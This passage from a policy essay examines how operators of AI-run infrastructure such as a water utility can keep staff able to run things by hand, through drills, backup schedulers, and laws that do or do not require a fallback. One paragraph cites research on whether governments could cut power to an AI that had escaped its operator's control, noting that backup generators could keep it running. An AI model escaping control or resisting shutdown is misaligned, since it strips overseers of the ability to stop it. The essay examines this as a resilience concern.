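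Other experiments have found that AI can help people learn. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, describes one with 211 participants in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. In another, with about 1,000 high-school students, an ordinary AI tutor improved practice results by 48 percent but lowered later exam scores by 17 percent. A version that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice results even more and did no detectable harm to exam scores. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across a population, because large usage datasets don't record what people can do without it.

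A utility could apply this cheaply by having its AI withhold the timetable until a trainee has written her own. She would get practice and immediate feedback from a system that might otherwise have kept her from learning.

### What keeps a skill usable

Bainbridge's simplest suggestion is to let operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. They may welcome this, since she knew of one automated plant where managers had to stay through the night shift or the operators would switch to manual control.

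The water utility could go further and take ten of its 60 stations off the AI permanently, with each operator working there for one month a year. If the AI saves $600,000 a year across all the stations, this would cost about $100,000 a year in lost savings, plus wages. In return, new staff would learn to schedule pumps from scratch, and the utility could keep checking how much the AI saves by comparing the other stations with these ten.

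Simulators let people practise handling emergencies that would be dangerous to create. According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but people need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommends teaching general strategies for solving problems instead of a fixed response to each fault.

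In the study of pilots, those who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings handled the false readings no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. In an earlier experiment by Casner and two other researchers, airline pilots responded well to emergencies presented as they had been in training, but less well when the same emergencies came as a surprise. Drills should therefore vary, and some should be unannounced. An unannounced drill also tests whether anyone notices the problem, which an announced drill can't do.

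Some official rules specify how often people should practise. Casner and colleagues report that US pilots may fly alone by sight after almost two years without flying, but lose the right to fly by instruments after only six months. The difference reflects 1971 research in which pilots who had not flown for four months kept their hand-eye skills but got significantly worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of their position. The North American electricity standard EOP-005-3 requires yearly grid-restoration training for control-room operators. Field staff with special restoration tasks must get at least two hours of training every two years, which seems very little for work they never otherwise do.

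A utility can work out its own practice interval by testing operators at different times since their last practice. Suppose they catch 90 percent of planted faults right after practising, and the rate falls by 5 percentage points a month. Practising every two months instead of every six would raise their average from 75 to 85 percent, for three times the training cost.

### Could it run for 72 hours without AI?

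The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, claims that in many cases the people who oversee AI could no longer do the job without it, but gives no measurements. Some people who work on AI safety propose that institutions such as hospitals and chemical plants should have to prove in a drill that they can operate for 72 hours without AI, under stress, with their current staff. The drill would record how long staff take to get the plant under stable manual control and how many errors they make. Afterwards, the AI would at first only give advice, while staff kept running the plant and compared their decisions with its suggestions.

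A three-day drill would require the water utility's staff to keep refilling its tanks, including at night. The tanks hold about twelve hours of water, so an eight-hour drill might succeed even if nobody refilled them. The three-day drill would also expose cabinets that nobody can unlock and instructions that no longer match the equipment.

Passing one drill is fairly weak evidence, however. An institution that would fail 30 percent of the time has a 70 percent chance of passing a single drill. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 10 percent, a regulator would need 29 passes in a row, because 0.9<sup>29</sup> is just under 0.05. The regulator would therefore learn more from several short drills in different districts and with different shifts than from one long drill a year, as long as each drill outlasts the tanks.

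Three days without a fault also wouldn't show how staff handle one. If mains burst twice a month on average, a 72-hour drill has only about an 18 percent chance of including a burst. The organisers should add simulated faults, and a regulator should choose the date, because managers may otherwise pick a mild week and their best crew.

The number 72 has no special justification either. Staff on a ventilator ward need to show what they can do in the first few minutes, while the Ukrainian electricity companies worked by hand for months. As with any short drill, a pass wouldn't show that the utility could give up the AI permanently.

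### When it makes sense to let a skill go

Societies lose skills all the time, mostly without regret. Few drivers can start a car with a hand crank, and teaching them would waste their time. Letting a skill go is reasonable if the chance of needing it is small enough or people could relearn it quickly.

It can be hard to tell which skills are obsolete. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in 2006, when satellite navigation seemed to have replaced it. The academy restored the training in 2015, partly because of worries about attacks on satellite signals. It could do so because other people still had the skill. A society can therefore let most people forget a skill at little risk if it pays a few to keep it, though a few experts couldn't visit 60 pumping stations three times a day.

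Drills can also do harm. The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 happened during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps in a blackout. Even routine practice can harm patients. If AI does add 8 percentage points to adenoma detection, for every 100 colonoscopies that doctors do unaided to stay in practice, about eight patients leave with an adenoma that AI would have helped to find.

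Frequent live drills can cause more accidents than the emergencies they prepare for. Suppose the utility needs manual operation for three days once every 20 years and drills for three days every year. Over 20 years, it would spend 60 days on drills and three on the emergency. If manual operation causes one burst main a month, the drills would cause two bursts. This is a good reason to drill in one district at a time, leave the physical limits in place and use simulators for the most dangerous situations.

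The most serious alternative to a human backup is a second automatic system, built in a different way by different engineers. It can act in a fraction of a second and, unlike a human operator, doesn't get bored or lose skill from lack of practice. Bainbridge herself thought that a failure that develops within a few seconds, without warning, needs a reliable automatic response. She says that nobody should build the plant if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

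An automatic backup works best when engineers can define the task exactly and the backup can be much simpler than the main system. But it may still share the main system's mistakes. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported in 1986, students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification. In a million tests, programs failed together on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

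Even so, an imperfect automatic backup can be better than staff who are out of practice. Suppose staff can handle 80 percent of AI failures, while a second scheduler can handle 99 percent, except when it shares the flaw that stopped the first. The second scheduler does better as long as shared flaws cause less than about 19 percent of failures. It may well be the right choice where outages are the main concern.

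A second scheduler from a different supplier can also help with lock-in. The board would have a rival system that already works with its pumps, so a vendor that doubled its price would have much less power over the board. But somebody still has to decide what both schedulers should do, notice if both treat the high district badly, and replace them when the city's needs change. A reliable automatic backup gives managers a reason to stop employing the people who could do this.

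Hand-operation drills don't fully preserve these abilities either, because someone who can start a pump may not know how to design a timetable for 60 of them. The utility would do better to have its own engineers build and maintain the backup scheduler. To build it, they would have to understand the pumps, the pipes and the needs of each district, and they would use that knowledge again whenever the system changed.

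## Laws and official guidance that require a fallback

Hand controls, drills and a home-built backup scheduler all cost money, and many operators won't pay for them unless somebody makes them. Existing and proposed rules demand very different things:

- **A policy on paper:** the operator writes down how it will manage the risks.
- **A stop control:** the operator can halt the AI.
- **A tested fallback:** the operator keeps a way to run the service without the AI and tries it out.
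- **A stated level of service:** the rule says how much service people must still get, and sometimes for how long.

If a rule requires only a written policy or a way to stop the AI system, a water utility could comply by writing a document in an afternoon or installing a switch. An inspector can judge whether a fallback is adequate only if the rule states the level of service the fallback must maintain.

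### Montana's missing shutdown duty

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), as Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced it, would have required any organisation that let AI control critical infrastructure to be able to disable that control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". The organisation would also have had to test a plan for continuing operations without the AI and review it every year. The bill did not define a reasonable time or specify how much service had to continue.

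The version that the Montana Legislature passed requires the organisation only to "develop a risk management policy after deploying the system". The policy must be reasonable and take account of a recognised framework, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's. The section now in state law, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), accepts a plan prepared under federal requirements in place of this policy and sets no deadline, test or penalty.

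Even this duty covers few systems. It applies to AI that is a substantial factor in a "consequential decision", which the act doesn't define, and it exempts AI that performs "a narrow procedural task". A vendor could argue that writing pump timetables is such a task. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) describes how legislators amended the shutdown duty out of the bill and calls what remains "pretty narrow".

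The rest of the act limits how government can restrict lawful computing. Any restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The original bill listed returning infrastructure to human control as one such interest, but the enacted version replaced it with writing a risk policy. A Montana regulator could still require manual controls, because the list is not exhaustive and such a requirement may not restrict computing at all. But the regulator might now have to argue in court that human control is a compelling interest, which the original bill would have settled. A later legislature could change the act.

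Several commentators have missed the amendment. Boeh (2025), in *Montana Leads the Way on Digital Liberty*, says the law includes override mechanisms and yearly reviews of fallback procedures. The Mackinac Center (2026), a Michigan think tank, says companies in Montana must create a shutdown mechanism. It also quotes the law as requiring an interest "in public health or safety", a phrase from the introduced bill that is not in the enacted one, so it was probably working from the wrong version. A legislator elsewhere who relied on either account could wrongly believe that Montana is already testing a fallback requirement.

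The copies in other states follow the weaker text or drop it:

- *South Carolina.* The South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) repeats Montana's enacted section almost word for word. It went to a House committee in January 2026.
- *Ohio.* The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, as a House committee reported it, is slightly stricter. The policy must *conform* to a recognised framework, and the operator must adopt it before deployment or within a reasonable period afterwards.
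- *New Hampshire.* Business NH Magazine's *‘Right to compute’ bill passes House while proposed data center precautions flop* traces the state's bill to a model text from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative policy organisation. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* imposes no duty on infrastructure and mentions a risk policy only as an example of a compelling interest. The House passed the bill in March 2026, and the Senate sent it to interim study in May, according to the docket for the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026).

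The Montana, South Carolina and Ohio texts all cite an AI standard, "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a mistake for ISO/IEC 42001. None of the copies restores the shutdown duty or the fallback.

Supporters of right-to-compute laws need not oppose a duty to be able to manage without AI. In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault argue that government should have to justify any restriction on lawful computing, but they accept that lawmakers can require "human override mechanisms" where AI runs critical infrastructure.

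### A person to watch the AI, or a button to stop it

California state senator Jerry McNerney's SB 833 would have applied to state agencies that use AI to operate or control access to critical infrastructure. The version in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) would have required a human to monitor the AI in real time and approve each action before it happened. The overseers would have had yearly training and written a yearly assessment.

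The approval rule had a large exception. An agency could review the AI's actions periodically instead if its own overseers found that prior approval was "substantially disruptive" to the AI's operation. Some exception is unavoidable because some commands come too fast for anyone to approve, but this one would have removed prior approval from the fastest systems, which are also the ones that people would find hardest to replace in an emergency. The provisions listed in the committee's analysis include no duty to keep the service running without the AI. An agency could therefore have complied even if its overseer could not write a good plan, as long as the overseer could reject bad ones.

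The Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to 0, and an Assembly committee approved it by 15 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025). Industry groups led by TechNet opposed it mainly because of a duty to report incidents, which McNerney agreed to remove. The bill then waited more than a year in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which considers what bills would cost the state. The committee held it on 13 August 2026, the last step listed in CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025). The legislative session ended later that month, so the bill failed without a vote by the full Assembly.

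Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can disregard or reverse its output, and can interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties will apply to infrastructure from December 2027 at the earliest.

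Article 14 concerns the state of the AI, not whether the service keeps running. A scheduler that stops sending timetables has halted safely, even if the tanks are empty by morning. Article 15 of the act lists backup plans as one way a maker may make a system robust, but does not require them. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires operators of essential services to plan for business continuity and disaster recovery, but does not require them to be able to manage without AI.

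The act's oversight rules could also miss the AI systems on which a city depends most, because of how the act defines high-risk infrastructure AI. The definition covers "safety components", which, according to the act's preamble, protect people or equipment but "are not necessary in order for the system to function". An alarm for dangerous pressure fits this description, but an AI that the waterworks cannot run without may not.

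Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, take a more flexible approach. They draw on the AI Act and international safety standards to set out four modes of human oversight, which they match to infrastructure sectors by task complexity, risk level and the severity of consequences. They are concerned that AI can handle the kinds of uncertainty covered in its training but performs poorly in cascading failures. This is a good reason to vary oversight by task. It also implies that people will most often have to take over during a crisis, so rules on oversight need to be accompanied by rules on fallbacks.

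Governments may be no better able to stop an AI than its operators are. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an AI that had escaped its operator's control. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power, so a generator that protects a service from an outage can also keep an AI running when someone tries to switch it off. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues add that policy proposals mostly concern who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

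### Research and guidance that nobody has to follow

US lawmakers took an interest in manual controls after Ukrainian crews restored power by hand in 2015. The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in December 2019 as part of a defence bill, created a two-year pilot programme at the national laboratories. Energy companies could volunteer to let researchers look for weaknesses and test analogue devices, physical controls and other ways of isolating the most critical equipment. The act also set up a working group to write a national strategy, which led to the 2022 strategy for cyber-informed engineering. The act didn't require any utility to install such devices or controls.

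CISA's CI Fortify initiative, from May 2026, is much closer to what a fallback needs. It asks operators of critical infrastructure to plan for weeks to months of isolation and to practise switching to manual operation. This goes well beyond present practice, since few respondents to the SANS survey could run their plants by hand for more than two days. Operators would also find it hard to meet this request if their AI ran in the vendor's cloud, because isolation would cut them off from it. Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications, so an AI-run waterworks could lose its scheduler in the same emergency that makes pumping difficult.

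A plan that covers months would protect better against lock-in than one that covers two days, because the utility would have time to look for another supplier. But CI Fortify is guidance, and operators are not legally required to follow it.

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, is meant to be binding. It extends existing cyber rules to data centres and to firms that manage other organisations' computers, and tightens incident reporting. The bill contained no duty to keep a fallback, according to evidence submitted to Parliament. Existing rules require operators of essential services to take appropriate measures to keep those services going, but the operator and its regulator decide whether those measures include being able to work equipment such as pumps by hand.

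Proposals to improve resilience can also call for more AI. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. It argues that operational resilience should be a central aim of AI security policy, and one of its three areas is making it easier to use AI to defend industrial equipment. This may well prevent attacks, but it would also give operators another AI system that they might have to work without.

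### Rules that state how much service must continue

Water companies in England and Wales must plan to supply at least 10 litres per person per day if the pipes fail. Compliance can be checked by counting tankers and bottles. American hospitals that treat Medicare patients follow a code that requires emergency power to reach essential circuits within ten seconds and staff to test the generators every month. Neither rule concerns AI, but both show that regulators can write a fallback duty in numbers.

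A numerical requirement guards against lock-in only if it measures whether people can run the system without the AI. A company could deliver its 10 litres in bottles for a week without employing anybody who can run the pumps. The rule keeps people alive during an outage, but it doesn't help the company stop using its AI.

Cash is a closer comparison because it is an older system that people can use when the newer one fails, and its everyday use is disappearing. Cash makes up only a few percent of purchases in Norwegian shops, but the law still gives consumers the right to pay with it. An amendment that took effect in October 2024 clarified this right, which covers purchases of up to 20,000 kroner at staffed premises where a business regularly sells to consumers. Banks must also be able to meet a surge in demand for cash when electronic payments fail.

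Sweden began by protecting access to cash. Since 2021, its largest banks have had to provide enough places to withdraw it that no more than 0.3 percent of the population, or roughly 32,000 of about 10.6 million people, lives over 25 kilometres from one. This standard is precise and testable, but the 2021 law did not require shops to accept cash, and a fallback made of several parts needs protection for each of them.

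In Norway, some customers pay in cash every day, so shops keep tills and change, and staff know how to handle them. A yearly drill lacks this advantage, but the water utility would get a similar one by running ten stations permanently without the AI.

Everyday use keeps a fallback working, but only at the capacity that everyday use requires. If 3 percent of purchases were in cash and every card payment failed, shops would have to handle about 33 times as much cash with only enough change and security vans for the 3 percent. Many customers would have no cash at home and would queue at cash machines, which also need electricity and a network. The Norwegian duty on banks to prepare for a surge in demand for cash is therefore as important as the right to pay with it.

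| Rule | What it requires | What can be missing even if everyone complies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana act, as introduced | A way back to human control and a tested plan to operate without the AI | Any particular amount of service | Legislators removed the duty |
| Montana act, as enacted | A written risk policy | A switch, a drill, trained staff | In force |
| California SB 833 | A person who monitors the AI and approves its actions or reviews them later | A way to run the service without the AI | Failed in committee |
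| AI Act, Article 14 | A way to override and halt the AI | Continued service | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest |
| CI Fortify | Plans for weeks to months of isolation, and practice in manual operation | Anything, since compliance is voluntary | Guidance |
| English and Welsh water rule | 10 litres per person per day | People who can run the pumps without AI | In force |
| Swedish cash law of 2021 | Cash withdrawals within 25 km for 99.7 percent of people | Shops that accept cash | In force |

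### Why operators spend too little

The operator pays for a fallback, while much of the benefit goes to patients, residents and businesses that would suffer in an outage. As the earlier example showed, a utility that counts only its own losses may scrap a manual layer that is worth keeping for society. RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) argues more generally that markets are good at cutting costs but often poor at preserving capacity for emergencies.

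Competition can take business from an operator that buys a fallback, even when the fallback saves more than it costs on average. Suppose two payment companies each have a 5 percent chance per year of a serious AI failure that would cost them $80 million, an average loss of $4 million a year. A fallback that would prevent the loss costs $3 million a year. But a company that goes without one can charge less until it has a failure, and customers can't see which company has a fallback. The company without one has a 60 percent chance of getting through ten years without a failure (0.95<sup>10</sup>), and by then the company that bought one may have lost its customers.

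The managers of a water utility face a similar problem. They pay for a fallback out of this year's budget, but the failure it guards against may come after they have left. They may also expect the government to rescue the service whether or not they have a fallback, since no government can leave a city without water.

### Mandates, audits, liability and public money

A mandate most directly addresses the problem of the two payment companies, because both must pay the $3 million. It works less well if a foreign rival is exempt. It also costs small operators the most per customer. If equipment and training cost $200,000 a year, a utility serving 100,000 homes would need $2 a year per home, while one serving 2,000 would need $100. Small utilities could share crews and equipment, or meet a lower standard that still covers the hospital.

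A legal requirement may produce only paperwork if no one inspects for compliance. Since 2018, US law has required water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and write emergency plans. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency said that over 70 percent of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 did not fully comply. The inspected systems may have been worse than average, but assessing risks and writing a plan is one of the easiest kinds of duty to meet.

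Audits are therefore necessary, and they should test what staff can do. The Mail & Guardian article proposes that a control room should sometimes work with part of its AI switched off, to see which decisions slow down and which operations have to stop. An auditor could watch such an exercise and compare the result with the stated level of service, which would reveal much more than reading the risk policy. New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring law is also a warning here.

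Under a liability rule, the operator could choose whether to keep a fallback but would have to pay for the harm if it didn't have one. If the water utility had to compensate the owner of every flooded shop and every patient whose dialysis was cancelled, it would have a much better reason to keep its manual layer, and its insurer might insist on drills. The law often doesn't require that much compensation. During New York's 1977 blackout, Julius Strauss, a 77-year-old tenant, fell on a dark staircase in his building. The state's highest court ruled in 1985 that he could not sue the electricity company, because the contract for lighting the stairs was with his landlord, not with him. The judges worried about exposing the company to claims from millions of people.

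That worry has some merit, because a bankrupt utility can't compensate anybody or pump water. Liability also does very little to prevent lock-in. A resident might prove that an outage injured her, but she would have trouble suing because the city can no longer choose another system.

Public funding makes sense for the parts of a fallback that many operators can share. RAND proposes a reserve of critical workers, with funded training places, incentives for experienced staff to stay, written procedures, and a pool of people who take part in drills and regularly renew their qualifications. It cites COBOL, an old programming language that few people still learn. When 24 million American workers lost their jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment benefits running.

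Programmers can help a utility in another state remotely, but a pump crew has to work on site and know where that utility's valves are. The hypothetical water utility needed 96 people to run all its stations by hand for fourteen days, so a regional reserve of 96 could be enough for it. If the same attack hit three such utilities, the reserve would be far too small. Public funding may also tempt each operator to cut its own staff and rely on the reserve. The government could reduce that temptation by requiring operators to pass a drill with their own crews before they can request outside crews.

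The regulator of a local monopoly has a simpler tool, because it usually decides which costs the utility may recover through bills. It could let the utility recover the cost of a fallback only if the fallback passes an unannounced drill. Customers would then pay for the fallback, which is reasonable because it protects them, although poorer households may need a discount.

### Would such rules hold back useful AI?

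Barkley and Chinault worry that broad AI rules make lawful computing subject to permission and leave small firms paying for compliance. They would prefer laws against harmful conduct. Such laws work well against fraud, where a court can punish the offender and often return the money, but they are poorly suited to preserving a fallback, because the trained crew is already missing by the time anyone can prove the harm.

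Their worry is relevant to how lawmakers write the duty. A rule that every pump must have a hand switch and an operator beside it would forbid better designs, including the float that starts a pump without either. Lawmakers could instead require that four in five homes have water for fourteen days without the AI, and let the engineers choose how. That rule wouldn't require approval of the AI or limit how much the AI does on an ordinary day, but it would raise the cost of installing AI, and some worthwhile projects would not go ahead. Where the AI's benefits are large and an outage would be a minor nuisance, as with a system that dims office lights, there is no good case for a fallback mandate.

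Timing also affects the cost. Suppose a hand switch costs $2,000 if a contractor is already installing a new controller, and $15,000 as a separate job later. For 60 stations, the utility would pay $120,000 now or $900,000 later. Pendleton and colleagues make a similar argument for all US infrastructure. They compare AI with the internet connections that utilities began adding in the 1990s and have struggled to secure ever since. They want federal and state governments, businesses and other organisations to act before fixing problems becomes prohibitively expensive, and they think AI investment has enough momentum to bear the cost of resilience measures now.

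This is a fairly good argument for requiring fallbacks in new installations. It is a weaker argument for requiring them in all systems at once, since a utility that rushes may buy the wrong equipment, and existing stations would still need the more expensive work. A legislature could start with new contracts and give older systems until their next replacement to comply. For pump controllers that might take fifteen years, and by then many of the people who remember how to run the stations by hand would have retired.
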